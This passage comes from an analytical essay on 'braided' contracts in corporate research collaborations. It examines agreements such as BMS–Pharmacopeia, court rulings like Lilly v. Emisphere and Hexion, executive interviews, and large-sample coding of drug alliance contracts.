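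BMS could easily produce a deadlock, because its committee members and executives needed only to keep refusing to agree. The executives had a duty to try in good faith to settle the matter, but an arbitrator would struggle to tell a sham disagreement from a real one. Pharmacopeia had an equal vote, but it couldn't use its veto in the same way because it had more to lose from a deadlock. If it held out to the end, BMS could leave with the licences and a final report detailed enough to continue the research, while Pharmacopeia lost its funding and remained shut out of work on those targets.

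BMS could also leave on 90 days' notice if a major drug company that it considered a competitor bought Pharmacopeia. BMS evidently didn't want to have to send quarterly reports to a rival.

### After the search

In the theory, the partners switch to strict, high-powered terms once they have something to develop. The royalty terms in BMS's agreement with Pharmacopeia are a good example. BMS owed royalties on sales whether or not a Pharmacopeia patent covered the product, because both companies accepted that Pharmacopeia's main contribution was speed. An accounting firm could inspect BMS's books once a year, and BMS had to pay for the inspection if it had underpaid by more than 5%.

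Gilson and colleagues describe BMS's licence for a compound as lapsing unless the compound reached certain stages of development in time. In the contract, however, that timetable applies only to compounds that BMS found useful against targets outside the project. BMS had a fixed number of years to reach each stage, from its own internal approval through human trials to regulatory approval. If it missed a deadline, it could keep the licence by paying part of the next milestone payment early. An arbitrator could apply these terms by checking dates and payments.

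BMS only had to make commercially reasonable efforts on the compounds the project was meant to find, comparable to those it made for its own compounds of similar value. Pharmacopeia received a written report every six months and could cancel the licences if BMS neglected the compounds or stopped developing them. Pharmacopeia could easily prove a complete stop, but slow progress would be much harder to prove.

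Pharmacopeia might also need a licence to BMS's own patents to continue with an abandoned compound. The companies had promised only to negotiate that licence in good faith, so its price remained open until one of them needed it. The options were supposed to prevent this kind of late bargaining. BMS had less reason to bargain hard over a compound it had given up, but it could still charge for data and patents that Pharmacopeia could get nowhere else.

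### Deere, Apple and Warner-Lambert

Gilson and colleagues chose the three contracts in their 2009 article to illustrate a continuum. Deere and Stanadyne's 2001 agreement is the least enforceable of the manufacturing deals. It renewed a five-year contract for another five years and mostly covers parts for machines that Deere already made. For parts that didn't exist yet, Deere promised only to negotiate in good faith, and a clause about matching competitors' offers left it almost free to buy elsewhere.

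Deere had run Achieving Excellence, its ranking programme for suppliers, since 1991. Twice a year, a team drawn from all the Deere plants that a supplier served graded it on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", which included attitude, responsiveness, communication and attention to detail. A supplier that kept the top rank, Partner, for five years in a row entered a hall of fame, as 21 did in 2006.

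The grades could also affect how Deere and Stanadyne split certain cost savings. The companies shared these savings equally, but if Deere decided that Stanadyne was no longer globally competitive, Deere kept all of them until Stanadyne caught up.

Deere's team can give a supplier a low grade for a bad attitude without a court having to establish that the attitude was bad. But Stanadyne had promised only to "strive" to meet the programme's requirements, and Gilson and colleagues regard this promise as unenforceable too. If a braided contract must include binding process duties, this one barely qualifies. Disputes went to more senior managers and then to arbitration, but Stanadyne had no vote on its own grades.

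The companies had also worked together for five years, so the hope of further orders, which Macaulay's businessmen relied on, could explain much of their good behaviour.

Apple and SCI's 1996 agreement is more legally enforceable. Apple made a binding promise to buy a minimum share of its main circuit boards and complete computers from SCI for three years. The share fell over that time, to 40% for circuit boards and from 40% to 30% for computers. If Apple fell short in either of the first two years, it could make up the difference in the third or pay SCI its lost profit. That payment amounts to expectation damages, which is high-powered enforcement. But the volume wasn't fixed, so if Apple sold fewer computers, SCI's orders shrank too.

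Apple and SCI left the design of the computers to a series of product plans. Apple had to provide the first within a month, and the two would write later ones together. SCI had to report regularly, open its factory to inspection and appoint a test engineer, who could move to Apple's premises if necessary. If either company wanted to change a product already in production, SCI had to set out the cost and other effects, and Apple alone decided whether to go ahead. Gilson and colleagues treat the promise to keep designing products together as unenforceable. Information flowed mostly to Apple, the customer, and there was no joint committee like the one BMS and Pharmacopeia had.

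Warner-Lambert and Ligand's 1999 agreement is similar to the Pharmacopeia deal. The companies agreed to look for drugs together, and only one of them would take a drug through regulatory approval and sell it. The agreement is less like an ordinary supply contract than either manufacturing deal, because when the companies signed it there was no product to order and there might never be one.

### Writing a missile contract together

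All of these companies signed first and then worked out the details. The US Department of Defense has sometimes started joint work before signing. Normally it writes a statement of the work it wants and sends it to several suppliers, each of which prepares a proposal alone. In alpha contracting, it chooses one supplier at the start, and the two write the statement of work, the request for proposals and the proposal together. The legal scholar Matthew Jennejohn argues in *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020) that this is braiding applied to the negotiation.

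His main case is a missile that the US Navy and Air Force could launch from beyond the range of enemy defences. Early estimates put its cost at several times what the programme could afford, so the military wanted the supplier's ideas before it settled the design. A chart separated the military's fixed requirements from everything open to discussion. One fixed requirement was the number of missiles to be bought each year, which the law had set.

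A board with five main members from each side then had to approve every change to the draft request for proposals. A similar board handled the cost estimates, and a panel of officers and company executives sat above both and settled any issues they referred to it. The idea came from engineering, where a board with a member from every speciality reviews each change because, for example, a structural engineer who alters a missile's outer shape may spoil its aerodynamics without realising it.

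Jennejohn thinks this strengthens the theory in two ways. First, Gilson and colleagues had already argued that preliminary agreements, such as letters of intent, are a form of braiding, but those documents rarely set up joint committees, whereas alpha contracting has them from the start. Second, the department and its suppliers have usually done business before and expect to do so again, so the threat of losing the next order should have been enough to keep both honest. They still set up elaborate committees, which Jennejohn takes as evidence that written procedures add to informal enforcement and don't merely replace it.

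The second argument is weaker than it looks. The department and a familiar supplier may have needed the committees to coordinate a complicated design rather than to discourage cheating. Jennejohn himself suggests that joint committees may also deal with problems other than hold-ups, such as technical knowledge leaking to other firms. His account of the missile programme also mentions no legal penalty for either side for withholding information or ceasing to attend. The committees were formal in that they had members, rules and minutes, but a braided contract needs enforceable duties.

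Jennejohn reports that assessments of the process found more trust between the two sides. He quotes one of them, a 1997 case study in which Mark Nissen writes that alpha contracting "appears to help foster" partnership before the programme proper begins. There was no similar programme without the committees for comparison. Jennejohn's essay isn't quite an independent test, because he wrote it for a conference in Gilson's honour and had helped with the research for the 2009 article.

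### What the texts leave out

Gilson and colleagues call the Pharmacopeia contract prototypical, not representative. They compare it to a robin, which illustrates what a bird is better than a penguin does, though both are equally birds. A contract chosen because it has every feature of braiding can show how those features fit together, but not how many other contracts have them. They describe their longer list, which includes deals for aircraft parts, photovoltaic devices and insurance data, as nonrandom.

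They also warn that individual contracts contain oddities and sometimes mistakes, so they concentrate on the central features. This is sensible because lawyers reuse old clauses and miss things. But a reader who already has a theory may overlook a clause that doesn't fit it, or treat the clause as an oddity. BMS's right to leave without cause is hardly an oddity, since the agreement spells out its consequences in several places.

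Their "just-so story" is consistent with the right to leave, since BMS's managers would want good information before leaving whether or not they had to reach a deadlock first. But because the story would also fit a contract that required a deadlock, the actual contract gives it little support.

Nor can we tell from the text how people behaved. BioCentury's *Pharmacopeia, Bristol-Myers deal* (2001) reported that BMS had made a milestone payment after Pharmacopeia identified a lead compound for inflammation. The compound probably came from the 1997 research, given the disease. The companies did business again in 2006, when Pharmacopeia licensed compounds from BMS, according to *Pharmacopeia and BMS Enter into an Alliance* (2006). They may have come to trust each other, or BMS may just have been shedding projects as it narrowed its research to ten disease areas. Neither source shows whether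 the quarterly reports were candid or whether a dispute ever went beyond the committee.

Jennejohn's other case, from the American Civil War, shows how misleading a contract can be on its own. The Navy had agreed verbally to buy an ironclad warship, the *Monitor*, from the engineer John Ericsson and his partners for $275,000. After rival builders complained, the Navy demanded a written guarantee that the partners would refund every payment if the ship failed. They signed, apparently because a member of the Naval Board had assured them that the Navy never meant them to suffer. Anyone who read only the contract would conclude that the builders had accepted the whole risk.

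## What courts and regulators have enforced

Lawsuits sometimes reveal how the partners to a contract behaved, because a court can make each side hand over its documents. Gilson and colleagues examine whether courts will enforce braided contracts mainly through a dispute between the drug company Eli Lilly and Emisphere Technologies, a much smaller firm. David Hamilton, a federal judge in Indianapolis, decided the case in January 2006.

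### Lilly's secret team

Emisphere made "carriers", chemical compounds that may protect a protein drug from digestion so that patients can swallow it instead of injecting it. In February 1997 Emisphere and Eli Lilly agreed to look for a carrier for parathyroid hormone (PTH), an osteoporosis treatment. Their scientists met the following month (Hamilton 2006, *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Emisphere Technologies, Inc*). Emisphere identified its best candidates, shared its test results and helped Lilly make several of the carriers by May. In April 1998 Lilly paid $4 million for an exclusive licence to use the carriers with PTH.

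The arrangement resembled the one between Pharmacopeia and BMS. Emisphere had to give Lilly access to all its relevant technology. According to a copy of the research agreement on the contract database Law Insider, a steering committee could extend the work by six months. This first agreement did not limit how Lilly used the information internally, but the PTH licence restricted both how Lilly could use it and which employees could see it. Under a second research agreement, Emisphere would own any improvements to the carriers that came out of the joint work, including those Lilly made.

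In January 2001 Lilly set up a separate team, without telling Emisphere, to test the carriers with other proteins, including GLP-1, a gut hormone used against diabetes and obesity. The results were promising, and Lilly started negotiating with Emisphere for a licence to sell GLP products. The legal blog Patent Baristas, which quotes the judgment at length, reports that during those talks Lilly filed a patent application for combinations of GLP with 56 delivery agents, some of them Emisphere's carriers.

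Emisphere read the application when it was published in September 2003 and accused Lilly of breaking the contract. Lilly asked the court to declare that it hadn't. After negotiations failed, Emisphere ended the contracts in August 2004. The trial early the next year concerned only whether Emisphere had been entitled to end them.

Lilly argued that the GLP team had relied on published research, but Hamilton didn't believe it. Two of the carriers in the application came from Emisphere's unpublished database, and colleagues who had learned about carriers on the PTH project had given the team a head start. He called Lilly's records a "sanitized paper trail". He also reasoned that if a partner with Lilly's resources could use what it learned in one project on its other projects, Emisphere would in effect have sold its whole business for the price of a single licence.

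He found three breaches. Lilly had used the carriers outside the PTH project, passed confidential information to employees who weren't on it, and refused to hand over the patent application.

Emisphere's chief executive, Michael Goldberg, told BioWorld that he had talked to the Lilly people every day but heard about the secret team only on the first day of the trial. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that regular contact makes a partner's conduct observable. Emisphere could observe Lilly's work on PTH, but the cheating took place in another part of the company. It came to light because patent offices publish applications, and Emisphere learned its extent only because a court could compel evidence. When a partner is as large as Lilly, a good record on the joint committee may be weak evidence of what the rest of the company is doing.

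### How heavy a penalty can be and still count as low-powered

Gilson and colleagues say that Hamilton had essentially three choices. He could have treated the contract as a patent licence and left Emisphere to sue for patent infringement, which they think would probably have got it nothing. He could have held that Lilly owed Emisphere a successful carrier and awarded damages for the failure to produce one. The third choice, which he took, was to enforce only the duty not to misuse shared information.

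The research agreement stated that developing new carriers was not Lilly's responsibility, so Hamilton could hardly have held Lilly to producing one. He also didn't have to choose between kinds of damages, because the trial didn't cover damages. The judgment shows that a court will punish misuse of a partner's information, but it is much weaker evidence that a court would refuse to enforce a promised result if asked.

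Lilly lost its licence and, in Hamilton's view, much of its investment in oral PTH. Emisphere Technologies, the winning party, put that investment at tens of millions of dollars. Emisphere could now license the carriers for PTH to Novartis, which had taken an option in case Emisphere won. Hamilton also ordered Lilly to hand over the GLP patent application. In September 2007, Lilly settled Emisphere's remaining claims, for damages and patent infringement, for $18 million. Dailey (2007), a lawyer writing on the blog Patent Docs, noted that this equalled Emisphere's entire research budget for 2006. He found no sign that Lilly had appealed. Emisphere later licensed its carriers for GLP-1 drugs to Novo Nordisk, in an agreement filed with the SEC, the American securities regulator.

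Braiding is supposed to rely on light penalties. Gilson and colleagues argue that losing a joint project after six years, though it seems heavy, was still a low-powered sanction because it punished cheating and not a failure to achieve anything.

This is a good answer to one of their two worries about strong legal penalties, which is that partners will stop telling each other bad news. Lilly would have broken no duty by reporting that none of the carriers worked, so the judgment gives laboratories no new reason to hide a failed experiment.

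It is a weaker answer to the other worry, that a party who can pin a breach on its partner takes all the gains. Emisphere had another buyer, on condition that the court let it end its agreement with Lilly. Hamilton found that Lilly's breach was real and serious, so Emisphere hadn't invented a pretext. But the next company with a better offer will have a reason to look for one, and a contract like this would make that easier, because it gave Emisphere ownership of any closely related invention that arose even partly out of discussions between the two companies' scientists. A cautious firm might respond to such a clause by sending fewer scientists to the meetings.

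"Narrow" describes what Hamilton enforced better than "low-powered" does. The size of the penalty still affects whether a party cheats, and here it depended mostly on how much Lilly had already invested. Lilly had little to lose in 1997, so forfeiture, like switching costs, deters least at the start of a collaboration.

Another judge might have ruled differently. Hamilton applied New York law, which the companies had chosen, and found an implied promise not to use Emisphere's information outside the licence. In 2009, a federal court in Florida remarked that Florida law seemed to impose no such duty.

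### A second factory, and Intel's customers

Gilson and colleagues cite a similar ruling about stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. From 1995 the Israeli firm Medinol made stents that Boston Scientific sold in the United States. To guard against supply interruptions, Medinol was to set up an "Alternative Line", which Boston Scientific could operate under licence. Boston Scientific instead built a secret plant in Galway, Ireland, under a scheme it called "Project Independence", according to Citeline's *Boston Scientific v. Medinol*. When Medinol learned of the plant, it ended the agreement and sued.

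In *Medinol Ltd. v. Boston Scientific Corp*, Hellerstein (2004) held Boston Scientific liable for breach over a secret plant, although no clause expressly prohibited the plant. The judge reasoned that, given how closely the companies had worked together, a licence to run one production line excluded running another, and that the secrecy showed bad faith. He ruled on liability without a trial and left damages for a later one. Boston Scientific (2004) pointed out that he had granted both sides' motions only in part and had dismissed the claims against two of its officials.

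The other example of a protected information exchange comes from competition law, and no court ruled on it. Computer makers can't design a new machine without knowing in detail how the next microprocessor will work. Intel gave them this information early, along with samples and technical help. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, accused Intel of cutting off three customers to make them license their technology to Intel.

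According to the FTC's complaint, the computer maker Digital sued Intel for patent infringement, and Intel responded by excluding it from the programme and asking it to return Intel's technical documents. Intergraph, which made engineering workstations, said Intel had demanded free use of its microprocessor technology as a condition of staying in. Compaq said Intel had excluded it for suing another computer maker over components that Intel supplied. Intel settled in March 1999, so these remained allegations. Gilson and colleagues say they take the complaint at face value.

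Under the settlement, Intel may not withhold, or threaten to withhold, information or processors to gain an advantage in an intellectual property dispute. It may withhold them for other lawful business reasons, and it has no obligations to companies that make competing processors. The settlement covers only the information customers need to use Intel's chips, not information that would help them make their own.

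Gilson and colleagues see the same principle here as in the Lilly case, because the FTC protected the exchange of information without forcing Intel into any particular deal. The comparison helps only up to a point, because Intel's duty came from a settlement with a competition regulator rather than from a contract. A regulator would have had much less interest in a small company that stopped sharing information with one partner. The settlement also kept information flowing between companies that were still in dispute. Hamilton's ruling did not do this, and Emisphere and Lilly had stopped working together before the trial began.

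### From agreements to agree to a duty to negotiate

Lilly and Emisphere had signed a complete contract. Many companies start exploring a project with much less, such as a letter of intent that leaves the price open. For most of the twentieth century, American courts treated parties as either fully bound or not bound at all, and they wouldn't enforce such a document. In 1916 New York's highest court refused to enforce a promise of "a fair share of the profits" because it was too vague, and courts treated agreements to agree later the same way.

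In 1987, Judge Pierre Leval created a category in between when he distinguished two kinds of preliminary agreement in a case involving a pension insurer and the Tribune Company. In the first, the parties have settled everything important and only need to put it in a formal document, so the question is when they meant to be bound. In the second, they have settled some terms and committed themselves to working out the rest. They must then negotiate in good faith, but either may walk away if they can't agree. In 2007, the legal scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott counted at least 13 states and seven federal appeals courts that had followed this framework.

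Leval's rule left open what a court should award when someone breaks the duty. Schwartz and Scott argued for reliance damages, which cover what the injured party spent on the exploration. Their argument starts with two companies that each promise to spend money at the same time to find out whether a project is worth doing. One company may be tempted to wait while the other spends. By waiting, it saves its money if the project turns out to be worthless, and if the project is good, it can bargain with a partner that has already sunk its costs.

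An example with made-up numbers, not taken from their article, shows how reliance damages deal with this. Two companies each promise to spend $1 million on a project that has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it is worth $5 million, which they will split. If one company waits to spend until it knows the result, the delay reduces the value to $4.5 million. It then has to spend its $1 million, so the two bargain over the remaining $3.5 million and get $1.75 million each.

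| Expected gain | Both spend at once | One waits | One waits and pays reliance damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that keeps its promise | $250,000 | –$125,000 | $875,000 |
| The other company | $250,000 | $875,000 | –$125,000 |

Without a remedy, waiting is profitable, and a company that expects its partner to wait won't start. If a company that waits has to refund its partner's $1 million, it does better to spend its own money on time. A court can order that refund without working out what the finished project would have been worth. But the partner has to prove the breach, and with these numbers, waiting becomes profitable again once the chance of proof falls below 62.5%. The remedy therefore works much better against a company that spends nothing than against one that spends too little, because underspending is harder to prove.

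Gilson and colleagues describe the exploration as buying an option. Each company promises to invest in return for the right to decide later whether to go ahead. They think a court should make a company pay what it promised to invest but never make it use the option. They also think expectation damages would be guesswork, because the companies parted before they knew what they would have built.

The watchmaker Swatch gave a company called Matterhorn exclusive rights to look for shops at 30 possible sites and promised to review its applications promptly. Swatch took four months over an application for a shop in Vail, then rejected it for reasons that a New York court found improper in 2002. The court awarded Matterhorn its investigation costs but not its lost profits, because the shop might never have opened. In the same year, a Tennessee court ruled against Dr Kandel, a urologist who had moved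 from New York on a promise that after a year his new practice would negotiate in good faith to sell him shares. The two sides negotiated but couldn't agree on how to value the shares. The court found no bad faith and awarded Kandel nothing.

In the Swatch case, though, the judge asked whether Swatch had reviewed the application and also assessed its reasons for rejecting it. Gilson and colleagues approve of the result, but they want courts to stay out of this kind of decision.

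### Judges who went further

Gilson and colleagues think that some judges misunderstood what the parties had promised. Their main example is *Tan v. Allwaste* (1997), in which Allwaste had signed a letter of intent to buy Geotrack. The letter was expressly not a binding agreement to buy, but it bound both sides to pursue the deal in good faith, and Geotrack promised not to shop the offer around. Allwaste then discovered that Geotrack had failed to pass payroll taxes on to the government, and withdrew. Geotrack's shareholders claimed that the taxes were an excuse and that Allwaste had decided to stop buying companies.

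The judge ruled that a jury could treat this as bad faith, and he put no limit on the damages. Gilson and colleagues object that Allwaste had earned its option by investigating Geotrack, so its reasons for walking away were irrelevant. I think they are right, at least if Allwaste withdrew as soon as it lost interest. If it had kept Geotrack off the market after deciding not to buy, Geotrack would have a better complaint, and a court could compensate Geotrack for the lost time without awarding the profits of a sale. The ruling only sent the question to a jury, so it doesn't show that Allwaste paid any damages.

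Even a defendant who wins may have to go through a trial. In 1992 the Delaware judge William Allen held, after a trial, that the seller of some broadcasting stations could change its mind despite a letter of intent. He acknowledged that he could perhaps have dismissed the case without a trial.

Federal appeals judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Venture Associates v. Zenith Data Systems* (1996) worried Gilson and colleagues more. Posner agreed that a seller could raise its price when the market rose, even if it knew that the buyer couldn't pay. It would be acting in bad faith only if it raised the price to drive the buyer away. The same demand could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the seller's motive, which is difficult to prove. Posner added that damages for breaking an agreement to negotiate might equal those for breaking the final contract, though he thought this unlikely.

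The Delaware Supreme Court later allowed such an award. SIGA Technologies owned an experimental smallpox drug, and PharmAthene wanted either to merge with SIGA or to license the drug. In 2006 the companies drew up a licence term sheet marked non-binding. They then promised, in binding contracts, to negotiate in good faith for a licence on those terms if they did not merge. The merger fell through, the drug's prospects improved, and SIGA demanded much more money. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2013) the court held that a party can recover expectation damages if the trial judge finds that the two sides would have reached a deal but for the other's bad faith. The trial court then set the damages at $113 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015.

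This is high-powered enforcement of a preliminary agreement, but it may do less harm to braiding than it appears to, because the judge has to find that there would have been a deal. PharmAthene could prove that only because the term sheet already contained the financial terms. Two companies that agree to explore something without knowing what they will find can hardly show which contract they would have signed. The companies most exposed are those that attach a detailed draft of the final deal to their agreement to explore. According to the theory, they have a good reason to do so, because partners who haven't settled how to divide the proceeds may start hiding results as the project succeeds. They would be sensible to state which remedies apply if the final deal never happens.

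### Hexion's silence

Another Delaware case involved Hexion, which agreed in 2007 to buy a rival chemical company, Huntsman, for $10.6 billion. If Hexion failed to complete the purchase, it would owe at most $325 million, unless it had knowingly and intentionally broken one of its promises. One promise was to use its "reasonable best efforts" to arrange the financing. As the financial crisis began, Hexion wanted to get out of the deal. It obtained an opinion that the combined company would be insolvent and, without warning Huntsman, sent it to the banks that were going to lend the money.

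The court ruled in 2008 that Hexion should have taken its concerns to Huntsman's managers, and that not doing so was enough to make its breach knowing and intentional. It ordered Hexion to keep its promises about financing but didn't order it to buy Huntsman. Gilson and colleagues read this as braiding, because the court enforced a duty to share information and solve problems together without requiring the purchase.

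The ruling on consultation is convincing. The best-efforts clause didn't mention talking to Huntsman, but the court still treated the failure to do so as a serious breach. Of these decisions, this one comes closest to enforcing a duty to tell a partner bad news.

The sanction is harder to see as light. Hexion's liability was uncapped once it had deliberately broken its promise. Huntsman received $750 million in cash in a settlement, including the $325 million fee and $425 million for claims that Hexion had disparaged it. Hexion had also agreed on a price and signed a definitive contract, so its situation was quite different from that of two companies exploring a product that nobody could describe. The lawyers had foreseen the main danger, that financing might fail, and had written terms for it.

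### How much should judges do?

Gilson and colleagues think judges err when they have no theory of what a preliminary agreement is for. They propose that courts hold the parties to their promised investments in exploration "and nothing else". They distinguish this duty to collaborate from a duty to bargain in good faith. A court that enforces a duty to bargain must believe that failing to agree can itself be a breach, and they think this misled Posner and the judge in the Allwaste case.

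In a later article, *Contract and Innovation* (2013), Gilson, Sabel and Scott give this advice more generally. They argue that companies work out new kinds of contract among themselves, sometimes with the help of trade associations, and not case by case in court as lawyers commonly suppose. A dispute reaches an ordinary judge only when the arrangement is already fairly mature, so they think the judge should follow the parties' own instructions. In their view, a judge can go wrong by applying the standard rules of contract law when the parties have agreed otherwise, or by substituting his own understanding of their business for the terms they wrote.

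The advice is sensible for sophisticated companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the decisions Gilson and colleagues praise. Judge Hellerstein relied on how closely the companies had worked together to find Boston Scientific in breach of a promise that was not in the contract. They could answer that he was enforcing the relationship the companies had built, but a judge who was substituting his own view of the business would probably say the same.

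Following the parties' instructions also doesn't always limit remedies. The agreement between Pharmacopeia and BMS let the injured side pursue any remedy the law allowed, so a court that deferred to it would have no grounds for limiting recovery to reliance damages. Companies that want limited remedies have to specify them in the contract.

### The disputes that reach a judge

All these decisions come from a small fraction of the deals that failed. Someone had to discover the breach, be able to prove it and have enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. Swiatek's *A Case of Broken Trust* reported that Emisphere had spent millions of dollars on the Lilly case. A company that quietly gave a joint project its weaker chemists would seldom appear in a law report, even if this happened all the time, and neither would a company that cooperated because it feared a lawsuit. So the cases can show what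 judges are willing to enforce, but not how often partners cheat or how often the threat of enforcement keeps them honest.

Gilson and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate a theory, and they acknowledge that litigated cases "can only provide some clues" about whether legal sanctions help. The injured side won most clearly in the cases involving a secret team and a secret factory. None of the judges had to decide whether a report was complete or whether a committee member had used a veto in bad faith.

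Many collaboration agreements also send disputes to arbitrators, whose decisions are usually private. Lilly and Emisphere had agreed on a procedure for resolving disputes, and Emisphere accused Lilly of ignoring it by suing in Lilly's home city. A later decision by the same Indianapolis court cites Hamilton's judgment for the point that a party can lose its right to arbitration if it doesn't promptly ask the court to halt the lawsuit.

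## Interviews and large samples of contracts

Most collaborations end without a lawsuit or arbitration. To learn how partners use their contracts in those cases, researchers have interviewed executives and coded hundreds of agreements clause by clause. Hadfield and Bozovic (2016) conducted the interviews most relevant to braiding for *Scaffolding*, a follow-up to Macaulay's study from half a century earlier.

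Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed 30 businesses in California, for between 45 minutes and two and a half hours each. They cold-called some from a random list drawn from a business database and reached others through personal contacts. Nearly all the people they spoke to were senior executives. They planned to ask everyone about an outside relationship that mattered to the company's innovation, but many companies on the random list said they didn't innovate. They asked those companies about an important customer or supplier instead, and recruited more companies that they expected to be innovative. Of the 30, 18 described themselves as innovative and 12 did not.

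The 12 interviewees sounded much like Macaulay's businessmen. They traded goods such as candy, plastic bags and motorcycle wheels, often relying on a conversation or an email, and most didn't know what terms were printed on their partners' purchase orders. One clothing manufacturer's order form gave customers no right to cancel. In practice, he let them cancel if production had barely started, and if it was well under way, he asked them to take the half-made clothes at a discount.

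The 18 innovators wrote long contracts with lawyers' help, and they kept going back to them. An advertising agency recorded every change to the work as an addendum. One executive said contracts for semiconductors now ran to a foot or more of paper. Yet, like the candy maker, these companies had no intention of suing. They said courts were too slow and expensive, and damages were hard to prove and harder to collect. The maker of a laser inspection system wouldn't consider suing even if a customer copied his technology. Like Macaulay's businessmen, the innovators relied on the threat of lost business and a damaged reputation. One electronics executive said "I cite contracts all the time", but added that neither side intended to use the contract.

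### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Hadfield and Bozovic argue that a company that never expects to sue still needs a long, lawyer-drafted contract to make its informal threats work. The threat to walk away deters a partner only if both sides know what would trigger it. The companies Macaulay studied could rely on the customs of their trade for this. In the plastic bag business, for instance, everyone knows that a customer who orders the wrong bag has to take it. Partners in a new kind of project have no such customs.

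Suppose a supplier delivers a device that is twice as fast as the customer expected but uses three times as much power. If asked whether the supplier broke the contract, an engineers' association might reply that there is no settled practice. A contract lawyer can give an opinion, and the other side's lawyer, trained in the same rules, will probably give a similar one. A court can always decide the case, because a claimant who can't prove a breach loses. So the companies can sign vague promises and let lawyers work out what they mean later, after they know what happened.

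Hadfield and Bozovic call this use of contracts "scaffolding". They build on work by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, who imagined parents hiring a caterer for a wedding. If the two sides leave the price until the week of the wedding, one of them may feel cheated and retaliate with poor service or a lack of cooperation. Agreeing on a price early settles what each side feels entitled to. In the interviews, contracts seemed to do this for the whole relationship, including events nobody had foreseen. Contracts also helped companies guess how much a partner still valued the deal. One interviewee used non-disclosure agreements to take "a temperature of the relationship", because a partner that is careless about small promises may not be serious about large ones.

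In both theories, the real penalties are informal. Gilson and colleagues, though, think a few legal duties need some enforcement at the start, while Hadfield and Bozovic's scaffolding can work without a court. One interviewee wrote memoranda of understanding even though lawyers had told him they were worthless, because they made clear what each side meant. If Hadfield and Bozovic are right, competing companies might benefit from a detailed written agreement that no judge would enforce.

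In the interviews, executives also described more guarded relationships than those in braiding theory. They worried that a partner would misread what they disclosed, or learn a secret from it. One said that you wouldn't want the other side to know you were evaluating your obligations. Their companies sometimes consulted the contract instead of talking to their partner. A braided contract makes reporting compulsory to overcome this reluctance, but the interviews suggest the reluctance is strong.

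Some of the answers don't fit scaffolding well. An executive who wanted to get out of a venture said he would look up what breaking the contract would cost, which is close to Holmes's view of promises. A few companies might have gone to court over a dispute that threatened their survival. Another interviewee described a contract that forbade using a partner's technology to improve one's own. He didn't know whether fixing a bug counted as an improvement, and said the question was never really resolved.

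Lawyers' opinions are also biased toward finding no breach, because lawyers don't count anything that can't be proved. The laboratory that quietly puts its second-best chemists on a project would pass. A partner who punished only what a lawyer would call a breach would therefore miss the kind of shirking that informal enforcement is supposed to deal with.

Hadfield and Bozovic collected no contracts from the companies, because executives are reluctant to discuss terms, and they make no claim about how common the pattern is. All 12 of their non-innovators were small, while the innovators had between ten and 75,000 employees. Since some innovators were small too, size probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups. Written agreements that nobody means to enforce may not be unique to innovation, either. Bernstein (2015), in *Beyond Relational Contracts*, studied the master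 agreements between manufacturers in the American Midwest and their suppliers, and concluded that most of them aren't designed to create legal obligations.

### Partners with other things to worry about than cheating

Interviews can't establish how many contracts contain the braiding clauses. In *The Private Order of Innovation Networks* (2015, published in the Stanford Law Review in 2016), Jennejohn compared the theory of Gilson and colleagues with a broad range of alliance agreements. He found that many lacked the clauses where the theory predicts them.

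His explanation is that their theory concerns only opportunism, while partners in a joint project face at least two other hazards. The first is spillovers, in which valuable technology leaks to other companies because the partners haven't settled who owns it. The second, which he calls entropy, is the difficulty of getting two organisations' routines to work together. Two honest, hard-working laboratories may produce results that neither can use if they measure the same compound in different ways. Each alliance faces a different mix of hazards, so its lawyers choose a different mix of clauses. Furlotti (2007), in *Planning for Risk or Planning for Performance?*, had already argued that contracts for joint technology work respond to coordination problems as well as to the risk of being cheated.

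The distinction between spillovers and opportunism is partly one of labels. Jennejohn (2022), in *Do Networks Govern Contracts?*, illustrates spillovers with iBio, a small biotechnology company that spent ten years developing vaccines with the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer then used technology from the partnership in work with one of iBio's competitors, and iBio sued it for breaking the licence terms. That looks a lot like cheating, and it resembles what Lilly did to Emisphere. American patent law supplies a better example of a spillover, because unless the contract forbids it, either co-owner of a patent may license it to anyone, including the other's competitors, without asking and without breaking any promise.

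Gilson and colleagues treat a unanimity rule as a way to draw out information, but it can also limit spillovers. Jennejohn describes a 2017 agreement between two drug companies, Vir and Alnylam, in which unanimity also lets each side block a transfer of jointly owned inventions or steer the research away from its own other projects. The veto that encourages the partners to share information with each other can thus keep it from reaching third parties. Counting committees doesn't show which of these purposes the lawyers had in mind.

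Scott (2017), one of the theory's founders, replied in *The New Institutionalism in Contract Scholarship*, an essay for the review site Jotwell. He welcomed both hazards as additions to opportunism. He thought Jennejohn's results, which he called preliminary, suggested that the broader account explains the variety of contracts better, though it makes the theory less tidy.

The two also disagree about the courts. Jennejohn holds that judges intervene more heavily than Gilson and colleagues think, using several legal doctrines at once to deal with whatever has gone wrong. In a footnote, Scott describes the Lilly judgment as limiting Emisphere's remedy to ending the agreement and keeping the scientific information. But the trial hadn't dealt with damages, and Lilly later paid to settle that claim. Jennejohn's argument is stronger on this case.

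### Counting committees in drug alliances

The largest test since 2020 is Jennejohn's 2022 article. He mapped a network of more than 30,000 drug industry contracts from 1995 to 2015, then collected 653 randomly chosen collaboration agreements and had them coded double-blind. The article is aimed at the older view, in Macaulay's tradition, that well-connected companies can rely on reputation and need less law. Although Jennejohn says the article doesn't engage directly with braiding, its data are relevant to it.

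Of the 545 agreements with usable data, 406 (74.5%) set up at least one joint committee, and 212 had a separate committee for patents. So the contract referee is common in drug research, but about a quarter of the agreements had no joint committee. That quarter is only a rough count of unbraided contracts, because an agreement without a committee may still require reports, as Deere's did with its supplier grades, and some committees may not need unanimity.

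Gilson and colleagues argued that companies in this business can't count on a long series of deals to keep each other honest. The sample supports this premise of the theory, since the partners in 77% of the alliances had no earlier deal with each other.

Jennejohn then used a statistical model of 512 agreements to examine which features of an alliance went with having a committee. He reads the model's estimates as changes in probability, so that a one-unit rise in how well connected the partners are makes a committee 31.9 percentage points more likely. That can't be right, because joint ownership of new inventions would then add 117 points. The estimates look like ordinary logistic regression coefficients, which describe changes in the odds (the number of contracts with a committee for each one without). The table converts them on that assumption.

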